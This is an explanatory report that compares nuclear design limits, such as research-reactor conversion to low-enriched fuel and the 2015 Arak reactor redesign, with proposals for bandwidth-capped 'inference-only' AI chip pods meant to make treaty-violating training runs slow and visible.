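# Nuclear limits by design as precedents for inference-only computing hardware

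## What do limits on nuclear equipment have to do with AI hardware?

A design limit restricts what equipment can do through the equipment itself or the way its parts connect, rather than through a promise about how the owner will use it. Since the late 1970s, for example, governments have been converting research reactors away from uranium fuel that could be used in a bomb. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on how many uranium-enriching machines it could have and how it could pipe them together. Some researchers now want a comparable limit on AI hardware. They would divide AI chips into small groups with only slow links between them. The chips could still run existing AI models, but training a large new model on them would take too long to be worthwhile. Hardware limited in this way is called inference-only compute.

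Interest in inference-only hardware comes from worry about where AI development leads. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from the view, held by a growing number of experts, that advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. They ask how governments could check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI development. A state's word would not be enough, because it might see a strategic gain in secretly breaking the treaty. The limit applies to training because Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is.

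Negotiators of nuclear agreements have faced a similar problem for decades. They wanted to prevent bomb-making without restricting electricity generation or research, which use the same machines.

### Uranium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, variants of the element with different atomic weights. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon designer would want around 90 percent.

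The boundary between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) lies between those figures, at 20 percent. Uranium at exactly 20 percent counts as HEU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around this line. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) estimates that a state with all the necessary facilities ready and tested could turn HEU metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Unirradiated HEU oxide would take one to three weeks. LEU would take three to twelve months, since the state would have to enrich it further first. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant amount in HEU, compared with 75 kilograms in LEU.

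Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Because one machine achieves very little, operators pipe many of them into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). More stages, or another pass through the same ones, enrich the uranium further. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an operator can therefore rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium. Baker adds that getting the material is the hardest step toward a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Much of nuclear control therefore focuses on the machines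 and stocks that supply the material.

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. States declare what material they hold and where. Inspectors then count and weigh items, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras to monitor material they cannot keep revisiting. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from misusing material, but it does not offer absolute assurance.

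Early detection helps only if there is still time to act. Breakout time is how long a party would need, after deciding to break the limits, to obtain what the limits are meant to deny it. According to *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (Brundage, 2025), the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of around a year, because a longer breakout time leaves more time to resolve a crisis through negotiation.

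### AI chips

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and calculate a gradient, which lists the direction and amount of change in each weight that would reduce the error. They then adjust the weights and repeat the process many thousands of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. During inference, the weights stay fixed and only tokens, which are short pieces of text, go in and out.

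The same chip can both train AI models and run them, but training takes far more hardware. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model at once for interactive users. Its example of training a model of that size assumes 8,000 racks.

Training and inference also differ in how much data the chips must exchange. In the most common way of spreading a training run over thousands of chips, each group of chips processes its own share of the text and then merges its gradient with those of the other groups. A gradient has an entry for every weight, so each merger moves about as much data as the model itself contains. A group serving a model it already holds needs to pass only tokens, which are tiny by comparison.

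Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, falls steeply with distance from the chip. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives figures for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. For every thousand arithmetic operations the chip can perform, its memory can deliver about 3.4 bytes. The fast links to neighbouring chips deliver 0.9 bytes, the network across a data centre delivers between 0.006 and 0.05, and an ordinary shared connection between sites delivers less than 0.0002. Operators of large training runs pay heavily for the fast connections, and a hardware limit can be set on those specifically.

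A pod is a group of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to chips outside. The bandwidth cap limits how much data may enter or leave the pod per second. Scher and Thiergart sketch pods of 128 chips with an outside link of one megabit per second, where a standard data-centre link might carry 400,000 times as much. They want a large training run to take about 100 times longer than it would on the same chips with normal networking.

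Baker's remark about centrifuges and this sketch of pods come from separate arguments, but they suggest a parallel. Fuel plants and weapons plants use the same centrifuges, and capped pods and training clusters use the same chips. In both cases, what the equipment can do together depends on how it is arranged, and the owner can rearrange it without buying better equipment.

### Denying, watching and redesigning

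Governments can restrain a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and dangerous uses, by denying people the equipment, as they do with export controls on advanced AI chips and suppliers do by refusing to sell uranium enrichment plants. Denial also prevents peaceful use unless the supplier offers something in exchange. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes an American arrangement of this kind, covering nearly 50 countries, in which partners receive fuel for ordinary power reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Denial also does little to restrain a state that already has the equipment or can build its own.

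Another approach is to let people have the equipment and monitor what they do with it, which is how nuclear safeguards work. For AI, proposals include keeping a register of what each chip has done and having an outside party re-run samples of the declared work. But the inspector has to get close to things the owner wants to keep secret, such as a model's code, weights and training data.

The remaining option, and the subject here, is to change the equipment so that misuse becomes slow or conspicuous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly separates controlling the movement of AI hardware from modifying its design. Nuclear specialists have older terms for this distinction. A 2002 IAEA definition, reproduced in *Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes intrinsic features, which result from a system's technical design, from extrinsic measures, which result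 from what states decide and undertake. Under this definition, intrinsic features include those that make extrinsic measures easier to carry out.

A design limit usually still needs to be checked. Somebody has to confirm that the fuel matches its label, or that nobody has run an extra cable between two pods. The design can make that check simpler. An inspector can verify a capped pod from its wiring, with cameras and occasional visits, and never needs to see the code, the weights or the data, which Scher and Thiergart consider a main attraction of the idea.

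No serious analyst claims that design can make misuse impossible. The US National Academies, in a study of proliferation risk for the Department of Energy, concluded that no nuclear fuel cycle is proliferation-proof and that a highly motivated, technically capable state will be able to overcome the barriers. Scher and Thiergart concede that bandwidth caps can't make misuse impossible either, but they say the caps deter large-scale training by making it burdensomely slow. Design limits should therefore be judged by how much they delay misuse and how visible they make it.

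### Earlier comparisons of nuclear and AI agreements

Several authors have compared nuclear and AI agreements, mostly their institutions and inspections. Baker's is the most detailed treatment of verification. It covers the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Russian arms limits and the bans on nuclear tests. Baker finds that in each of these areas, the strongest widely used system of checks has had no known major failure. However, this record rests on only a few known attempts to cheat, and weaker earlier systems did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under basic safeguards agreements, which concentrated on sites the state had declared.

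Baker draws "qualified optimism" about AI from this history, arguing that, given enough preparation, checks on large-scale training would pose problems no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. Baker also lists differences, some of which make AI harder to monitor and some easier. Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious counterpart. But the supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Brundage thinks this concentration makes computing easier to monitor than nuclear technology.

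Even good monitoring may not resolve a dispute. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers, governance and handling of rule-breaking in five arrangements: the IAEA, the START arms treaties, the chemical weapons organisation, the Wassenaar export-control group and the Biological Weapons Convention. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. The IAEA has inspectors, but it can only report what they find and leave action to the Security Council and member states. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about the country. In Brundage's view, an "IAEA for AI" might therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

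Krawec (2026) makes the most practical comparison in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, going through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looking for an AI counterpart to each. One tool is the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. Its counterpart would be a confidential inventory of everything in a data centre, including networking hardware. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because no body has the power to demand it. Inspectors of capped pods would need such an inventory because the cap is in the networking hardware.

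These works discuss equipment design only briefly. Baker mentions in an appendix that the Iran deal had the IAEA verify that a reactor was rebuilt to make its products less suitable for weapons. Scher and Thiergart draw a more direct link to AI hardware. They warn that a cap made of replaceable networking equipment would be very easy to abandon if domestic priorities changed, and cite the American withdrawal from the Iran deal as an example.

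### When a design limit works

A design limit works when the permitted use does not need the property that the forbidden use needs, and when undoing the limit takes long enough for others to notice and respond. These two conditions are this report's inference from how design limits operate, and should not be attributed to the sources above.

A limit on uranium enrichment can block a dangerous use without hindering a permitted one, because the two uses need different levels of enrichment. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs far more, so a 20 percent ceiling does not restrict the reactors. For AI chips, the corresponding property is fast communication between pods, which the usual training methods need but serving text from a model that fits inside one pod does not. This difference could shrink if engineers learn to train with much less communication,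 which is an active field of research, or if the models people want to use outgrow the pod.

Klyman and Piliero doubt that AI has any dividing line of this sort. They argue that nuclear power can do without bomb-grade uranium, but that no special "mode" separates a harmless AI system from a harmful one, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They are right about how people use finished models, and a bandwidth cap would not stop the terrorist. The cap instead separates running existing models from making larger ones. Whether that line is worth defending depends on how much of the danger lies in models nobody has trained yet.

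The condition about time comes down to a comparison:

breakout time > time to notice + time to respond

The IAEA's estimates show how much a design limit can lengthen the time a state needs to turn stolen material into bomb components. Suppose inspectors visit a store once a month. If the store holds highly enriched uranium metal, a state could remove it the day after a visit and have bomb components before the next one. If it holds low-enriched uranium, the inspectors would return at least two months before the state could finish the components. This estimate assumes that any enrichment plant the state needs is ready, and a larger or faster plant would shorten those two months.

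For a capped data centre, breakout time is the time needed to replace the networking equipment plus the time needed to carry out the training run that the cap was meant to prevent. Replacing the equipment may be quick, so most of the delay would have to come from the run itself. Brundage thinks it plausible that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, and equally possible that the most dangerous activities will need months. Cameras might reveal the rewiring on the day it happened, but a government would need to have decided beforehand how to respond, since a training run of a few weeks leaves little time to work that out.

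## Can a reactor be designed so that it cannot serve a weapons programme?

No design can make a reactor useless to a weapons programme, because any reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials along with highly enriched uranium. But designers can change how much plutonium a reactor makes, how well that plutonium suits weapons and how hard it is to get at. The best-documented example is a reactor near Arak in Iran. The redesign agreed in 2015 would have cut its expected output from about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year to roughly a sixth of that, while leaving it at least as useful for research.

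### How a reactor makes plutonium

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons. One of these has to split another uranium-235 atom to keep the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs many of the others and becomes uranium-239, which soon decays into plutonium-239.

The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends first on its power, since producing more heat means splitting more atoms each day, which leaves more spare neutrons. Israel's Dimona reactor was rated at 26 megawatts of heat when it started up in 1963. *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, a 2014 technical paper by Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues, cites an estimate that Israel later raised the rating to at least 70 megawatts. An owner may therefore be able to raise a reactor's power above its original design limit.

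A reactor's fuel affects how much plutonium it makes, because the plutonium comes from uranium-238. Natural uranium contains 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while fuel enriched to 19.75 percent contains about four. A reactor of a given power needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 with either fuel, so a core of enriched fuel contains far less uranium-238, and plutonium production falls almost in proportion.

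The choice of fuel depends in turn on the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary ("light") water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so light-water reactors need enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, so a state can run a heavy-water reactor on natural uranium without an enrichment plant. India, Israel and Pakistan make weapons plutonium in reactors of this type.

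The longer fuel stays in the core, the less suitable its plutonium becomes for weapons. When plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, but about 27 percent of the time it becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can set off a bomb too early. The United States calls plutonium weapons-grade if less than 7 percent of it is plutonium-240, so an operator who wants good weapons material removes the fuel early. Poor quality is only a weak barrier, though. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state using first-generation bomb designs could still get a reliable yield of one or a few kilotons from plutonium with 19 percent or more plutonium-240.

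Removing fuel early is easier in some reactors than in others. Operators can refuel heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which the United States Institute of Peace's *Iran Fact File* lists among the reasons these reactors cause concern. Small reactors with long-lived cores, by contrast, would run for years on a single load of fuel. *Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009) describes them as a way to bring nuclear power to developing countries without adding to the risk of proliferation. Plutonium would still build up in these cores, but if the core is also sealed, the owner has no routine reason to open it, so opening it would look suspicious.

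Finally, a state has to separate the plutonium from the intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel. This step, called reprocessing, requires a remotely operated chemical plant behind heavy shielding. The IAEA assumes that a state would need one to three months to separate enough plutonium for a weapon. A state without such a plant cannot use its spent fuel in a bomb, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it could in theory build a small "quick and dirty" one in secret.

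None of these choices is enough on its own. Iran's Bushehr power station uses light water and enriched fuel, but it is very large, at 3,000 megawatts of heat. If its operators removed a year's worth of fuel after several months, the fuel would contain about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. The IAEA assumes that a first-generation weapon needs 8 kilograms. The plutonium at Bushehr is one reason IAEA inspectors visit every quarter.

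### Proliferation resistance, from 1946 to the Generation IV forum

In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in something that would spoil them for bombs but not for reactors. The report said that a state could reverse this, but that doing so would take a large effort and considerable skill. Denaturing has held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238, but the Department of Energy's 1997 finding means that plutonium-240 does not protect plutonium in the same way.

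Governments returned to the question in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977 to 1980). They expected nuclear power to grow quickly and worried that reprocessing would put separated plutonium into ordinary commerce. The United States ran its own study of alternative systems in the same period. In 2000 an Energy Department task force again found no "silver bullet", though it still placed great hope in better designs. Pilat, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, observes that this hope has recurred "with little practical consequence".

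The IAEA's 2002 definition of proliferation resistance covers both intrinsic features, such as a reactor's power and fuel, and extrinsic measures, such as admitting inspectors and sending spent fuel abroad. Design also affects what inspection costs, because planning for an IAEA camera at the start avoids having to drill a hole in the wall for it later. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, estimates that drilling such a hole in a nuclear facility could cost more than $100,000.

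Also in 2002, the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments developing six types of advanced reactor, set up a working group to assess how well each would resist misuse. The sixth revision of its method is the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). Analysts first define the challenge, including the state's capabilities and its strategy. The Generation IV International Forum considers four strategies:

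- diversion, in which the state takes material out of a declared plant;
- misuse, in which it uses the plant to make material it has not declared;
- breakout, in which it abandons its commitments openly;
- replication, in which it copies the technology at a secret site.

The analysts then work out how the nuclear system would respond, and express the result in six measures:

- technical difficulty: the skill and equipment the state needs to overcome the barriers;
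- cost: the money and staff it must commit;
- time: the least time it needs to get through;
- material type: how useful the resulting material is for a weapon;
- detection probability: the chance that inspectors notice;
- detection resource efficiency: how much safeguards work it takes to achieve that chance.

A separate set of measures covers theft and sabotage by terrorists or other outsiders.

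Detection depends on inspectors as well as on the reactor, and specialists differ over whether a design should get credit for it. When the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory (2019) compares designs, it gives no credit for safeguards, even though it expects operators to apply them in full. This test is harsher, and more useful where a government might expel the inspectors. The forum's method, which counts detection, gives a better picture of the risk while inspectors can still work.

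### The Arak reactor

A dispute over Algeria showed how much lower power and enriched fuel could reduce a reactor's plutonium production. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there. American analysts thought from satellite images that its power might be as high as 50 megawatts. At that power, using natural uranium, it could have made 10 to 13 kilograms of plutonium a year. China replied that the reactor would have a power of 15 megawatts and use fuel enriched to 3 percent. The American estimate fell to slightly less than 1 kilogram a year, and the crisis ended once Algeria also committed to IAEA safeguards.

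Iran's reactor at Arak, which Iran now calls Khondab, was also a heavy-water design for natural uranium. In 2005, France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to help Iran obtain a light-water research reactor instead. Iran regarded Arak as a national achievement and would not scrap it, but the head of its atomic energy organisation said in 2014 that Iran could change the design to make less plutonium. Ahmad and colleagues proposed doing this by using enriched fuel in a smaller core and cutting the power from 40 megawatts to 20 or 10.

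This would not have harmed the reactor's civilian work, because research and medical-isotope production need spare neutrons, and natural uranium absorbs nearly all of them. A core with fuel enriched to 5 percent could supply as many useful neutrons at 10 megawatts as the original core could at 40. That work did not need the large mass of uranium-238 that made the original core so good at producing plutonium.

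Negotiators adopted a similar design the next year. *Annex I*, the technical part of the 2015 agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes it in detail. The table compares this design with the original, which Ahmad and colleagues reconstructed because Iran had not released full details.

| | Original design | 2015 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Power (heat) | 40 megawatts | at most 20 megawatts |
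| Moderator | heavy water | heavy water |
| Fuel | natural uranium, 0.7% uranium-235 | uranium enriched to at most 3.67% |
| Uranium oxide in the core | 10 tonnes | about 350 kilograms |
| Plutonium a year | about 8 kilograms | about 1.3 kilograms |

Neither source states the yearly totals. For the original, Ahmad and colleagues calculate that a full core of spent fuel would contain 27 kilograms of plutonium after about 3.5 years in the reactor, or nearly 8 kilograms a year. For the new core, the EEAS annex gives about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at the end of a 250-day cycle, at 78 percent purity, which implies about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium in total. If it ran for 300 days a year, as the paper assumes for the original, it would make about 1.3 kilograms a year.

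The agreement also required a design that would not make weapons-grade plutonium "in normal operation". The original design would have met that test too if Iran had left the fuel in for 3.5 years, because 21 percent of the plutonium would have been plutonium-240. Removing the fuel early would yield purer plutonium from either core, but the original could still yield several kilograms of it, while the new core would contain less than one. The smaller quantity of plutonium is therefore a much stronger protection than its lower quality.

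Iran also had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel and heavy water, and fill its openings with concrete. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done so and that the vessel could not be used again. The requirement went further than the 2014 proposal, which would have put the smaller core in the original vessel.

The agreement added extrinsic measures to these physical changes. Iran would send all the reactor's spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran. It would do no reprocessing for 15 years, except to extract medical and industrial isotopes. It would also need approval for any hot cell (a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material) larger than six cubic metres. The IAEA would check that the construction matched the approved plans, and a partnership of Iran and the other signatories would make the first load of fuel outside the country.

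The project moved slowly. China's state nuclear company signed a contract for preliminary design work in April 2017, according to the NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by February 2021 Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records. But Iran kept building to the new design, at least until 2023. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Iran began testing the redesigned cooling systems without fuel in March 2021 and had made dummy fuel assemblies for the new core by 2023.

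Iran told the IAEA that the reactor would start up in 2026, but Israel bombed it on 19 June 2025, when it contained no nuclear material. The Israeli military said it had aimed at the core seal, which it called "a key component in plutonium production", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The redesign evidently did not reassure Israel, which distrusted Iran. The reactor has never run, so its low plutonium output has only been calculated.

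### The dispute over technical fixes

The main objection to proliferation resistance, which the National Academies raised, is that a capable state can overcome the barriers. The state owns the reactor and controls access to the site. Pilat expects technical barriers to work better against terrorists, who may be unable to process difficult material, and against states with little nuclear expertise.

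In the 2000s, some supporters of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American programme, wanted reprocessing plants to leave plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements so that it would be less attractive for weapons. The mixture might be harder to steal, but most states could separate out the plutonium. The mixture's radiation would also interfere with the measurements that inspectors use to account for plutonium, so this intrinsic feature could weaken the safeguards it was supposed to support.

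A redesigned reactor also leaves other routes to plutonium open. The owner can put natural uranium in or around the core, where spare neutrons will turn some of it into plutonium. The IAEA has to watch for this even at light-water research reactors that make little plutonium in their own fuel. The Arak redesign provided 25 channels in or beside the core for irradiating materials, which made it a good research reactor but also gave inspectors more places to check. Iran could also have built a second reactor. Lewis warned in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that if the agreement collapsed, Iran would be free to build another heavy-water reactor and a plant to extract its plutonium.

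Enriched fuel also gives the owner a civilian reason to enrich uranium. Ahmad and colleagues thought this problem was manageable at Arak. About 1,300 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could supply a 20-megawatt core with 5 percent fuel, so the reactor could not justify a large enrichment plant. They preferred 5 percent fuel to 19.75 percent partly because uranium enriched to 19.75 percent needs much less further work to reach weapons grade.

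The label "proliferation resistant" can also help to spread sensitive technology. NNSA now offers to help American companies design reactor cores that make less plutonium, and presents proliferation resistance as an advantage in export markets. Such a core poses less proliferation risk than a standard core in the same reactor. But if a government approves a sale only because of the label, the buyer gains a reactor and the expertise to run it. Whether that sale makes the world safer depends on whether another supplier would otherwise have sold the buyer something worse.

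In *The Iran Deal's Building Blocks of a Better Nuclear Order*, Perkovich (2016) acknowledges that by accepting enrichment in Iran, the deal made it easier for other states to demand the same. But he argues that it also gave governments a basis for insisting on strict limits wherever enrichment went ahead, and that the Arak redesign applied the same principle of matching equipment to civilian needs. Russia and others maintained that the deal set no precedent.

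Defenders of design limits reply that getting around them takes time and that others can see it happening. Ahmad and colleagues worked through the steps for an Arak reactor converted to fuel enriched to 5 percent. Iran would first have to make about 2,700 natural-uranium fuel rods. It would then have to swap out the enriched fuel and run the reactor at 40 megawatts for nine months, which IAEA inspectors would quickly notice. Separating the plutonium would take further months, even with a secret reprocessing plant ready. They put the total at a year or more, compared with significantly less than six months for Iran's enrichment programme at the time. Their estimate assumed that the old vessel was still in place, so removing it should have made the return to natural uranium even slower.

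This is a strong argument for redesigning a reactor that a state already has or is determined to build. It is a weaker argument for supplying a new one, because the year of warning helps only if other governments act on it.

The warning does not depend entirely on inspectors, because a reactor is hard to hide. The IAEA has not visited Arak since May 2025 and monitors the site by satellite. The IAEA's director could still tell the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair any of the bombed facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Enrichment plants are easier to hide. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was.

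## What did converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel achieve?

Conversion removed bomb-usable uranium from dozens of civilian sites, and most of the converted reactors went on doing much the same research. But after 48 years, several powerful reactors that use hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year have not been converted. Plans for new power reactors have also reopened the question of whether 20 percent enrichment was the right limit.

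Research reactors are built to produce neutrons rather than electricity. Scientists use the neutrons to study materials, test reactor parts and make medical isotopes. Many experiments need a high neutron flux, meaning that many neutrons cross each square centimetre every second. Designers achieve this by concentrating a lot of fission in a small core. HEU makes this easier because it contains little uranium-238, which takes up space and absorbs neutrons.

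The United States first offered research reactor fuel to other countries in 1955, enriched to only 20 percent. In 1958 it began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU), mainly to improve the reactors' performance, and most existing reactors switched to it. Brown and Glaser report in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016) that American HEU exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone and nearly 18 tonnes in total by 1978. That year, as worries about proliferation grew, the US government set up a programme to reverse the switch.

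### Fitting more uranium into the same core

The amount of uranium-235 in a core determines whether the reactor can start and how long it can run before refuelling, so a converted reactor needs at least as much as before. If the enrichment falls from 93 percent to 19.75 percent, the same amount of uranium-235 comes in 4.7 times as much uranium. The added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs still more fuel to compensate. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) multiplies the figure by a further 1.2 to 2, depending on the reactor, so it takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to replace each kilogram of highly enriched uranium.

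All this uranium has to fit into the same space, so engineers have to pack more of it into each cubic centimetre of fuel. A core of a different size would disturb the experiments and neutron beams arranged around it. Changing the cooling channels would mean redoing safety calculations that rest on long experience with the existing channels.

Much research reactor fuel consists of thin plates containing a powdered uranium compound mixed with aluminium and sealed in more aluminium. Manufacturers can fit in more uranium by adding powder, but above 50 to 55 percent powder by volume, the plates become harder to make and more likely to fail. To go further, they need a compound with more uranium in each particle, or a solid foil of uranium alloy instead of powder. The National Academies list the densities each type of fuel has reached.

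| Fuel | Uranium density (grams per cubic centimetre) | Role in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide powder | 1.7 in 1978, later 2.3 | early conversions |
| Uranium oxide powder | 1.3 in 1978, later 3.2 | early conversions |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride | 0.5 in 1978, later 3.7 | TRIGA reactors, a common American type |
| Uranium silicide powder | 4.8 | many medium-power reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum powder | 8 to 8.5 | intended for European high-performance reactors |
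| Uranium-molybdenum foil | up to 15.9 | intended for American high-performance reactors |

Silicide fuel became available in the late 1980s. Reactors in France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland have since converted to it, and many conversions caused no significant loss of performance. The most powerful reactors need denser fuel, which has been much harder to develop.

Early tests of uranium-molybdenum powder on small plates went well. In 2003, full-sized plates failed in two European tests because the alloy reacted with the surrounding aluminium and the plates bulged. A bulging plate can obstruct its own cooling and release radioactive material into the reactor. When researchers re-examined some of the small plates, they found the same reaction at an early stage, but those plates had been too small to bulge. Adding silicon or coating the particles reduced the reaction, but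 the improved plates still swelled rapidly well before delivering as much energy as the most demanding European reactors require. The foil's aluminium covering peeled away until developers put a layer of zirconium between the two.

Conversion can also reduce the neutron flux. An international evaluation in 1980 proposed that conversion should cause at most a marginal loss of flux at a given power. The University of Missouri and Oak Ridge National Laboratory plan to run their reactors, two of the most demanding in the United States, at higher power after conversion to make up for weaker performance. The reactors will then need still more uranium-235 to run for as long between refuellings.

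### Why operators agreed

Operators had little reason of their own to convert. Conversion can take most of a decade even when suitable fuel exists, and its main benefit, a lower risk of theft or proliferation, goes to everyone else. The United States therefore pressured operators to convert and helped them do it.

The United States pressed reactor operators to convert by restricting the supply of HEU. Stahl's early report on candidate fuels, *The Status and Development Potential of Plate-Type Fuels*, attributes renewed work on fuel development to State Department restrictions on HEU shipments. A 1992 law, the Schumer Amendment, went further by requiring countries that wanted American HEU for research reactors to commit to converting them. An operator who refused could lose an important supplier.

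In return, the programme paid to develop new fuels and accepted conditions that protected operators. A replacement fuel had to pass irradiation tests, be available from a commercial manufacturer and last about as long as the old fuel. It also had to meet safety requirements without significantly harming the reactor's work. Governments sometimes paid for fuel or reactor improvements. The National Academies describe how negotiators also dealt with local concerns. Chile would convert only if it could make the new fuel itself, so its partners helped it build a plant and train staff, which took ten years. Mexico did not want a bilateral deal with the United States, so the IAEA arranged an international one.

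The United States and Russia also took back fuel they had supplied, which relieved operators of a difficult waste problem. According to the National Academies, 1,264 kilograms of HEU had gone back to the United States and 2,121 kilograms to Russia by the end of 2014. A third effort had removed 1,825 kilograms of HEU and plutonium that the two return schemes did not cover. Slightly more than 60 tonnes of HEU remained in civilian stocks worldwide.

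Russia's choices show how much conversion depended on incentives. The Soviet Union began a conversion programme in 1980, and nearly all the reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel have converted. At home, Soviet officials saw little proliferation risk in civilian HEU because the country already had nuclear weapons, and Russia has preferred guarding the material to converting its reactors. A joint study with the United States led to the conversion of one Russian reactor and found that others could be converted too. But cooperation largely collapsed in 2014, and Russia stopped accepting American money for the work.

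### What the count of 111 includes

According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), the United States has helped convert, or has verified the shutdown of, 111 reactors since 1978. The latest entry is a pair of cores at Kyoto University's critical assembly, a very low-power reactor for experiments and training. NNSA (2024) had counted the assembly's third core as number 110. The total also includes medical isotope facilities, which NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* listed as five of the 109 entries at the time.

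The programme's total includes closures. In 2017 it stood at 95, with 69 conversions and 26 shutdowns. Shutdowns had become more common as the easier conversions ran out. The programme recorded 18 conversions and 6 shutdowns from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns from 2009 to 2014. The National Academies found that very few of the closures resulted from efforts to reduce HEU. Most of the reactors had become obsolete, lost their purpose or cost too much to run. Closing a reactor still reduces the risk if its fuel is removed, but it is little evidence of whether operators will accept a design limit.

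The programme counts a reactor as converted once it contains a single LEU fuel assembly, so even a genuine conversion may leave HEU on the site for years. The University of Michigan's reactor was counted as converted in 1981, but its spent HEU remained there until 1987. The National Academies therefore asked the programme to report completed conversions separately, along with how much HEU it had removed from reactor sites.

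In 2016, the National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used HEU or planned to. More than 40 percent of those using it were in Russia. About half of the Russian reactors were critical assemblies and similar facilities, which hardly consume their fuel. Such a facility can hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HEU that is only slightly radioactive, which makes it easier to steal than ordinary spent fuel. One of these facilities may therefore matter more than several small reactors, even though it counts as only one reactor in the total.

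### Delays at the most powerful reactors

The programme's deadline has been pushed back repeatedly. In 2004 it planned to finish by 2013, but by 2014 the target was 2035. Part of the delay came from adding reactors to the list, which grew from 105 in 2005 to 200 in 2010. Most of the rest came from difficulties with the dense fuels. Von Hippel (2004) had thought nearly all the remaining research reactors above one megawatt could convert by about 2012 if those fuels succeeded.

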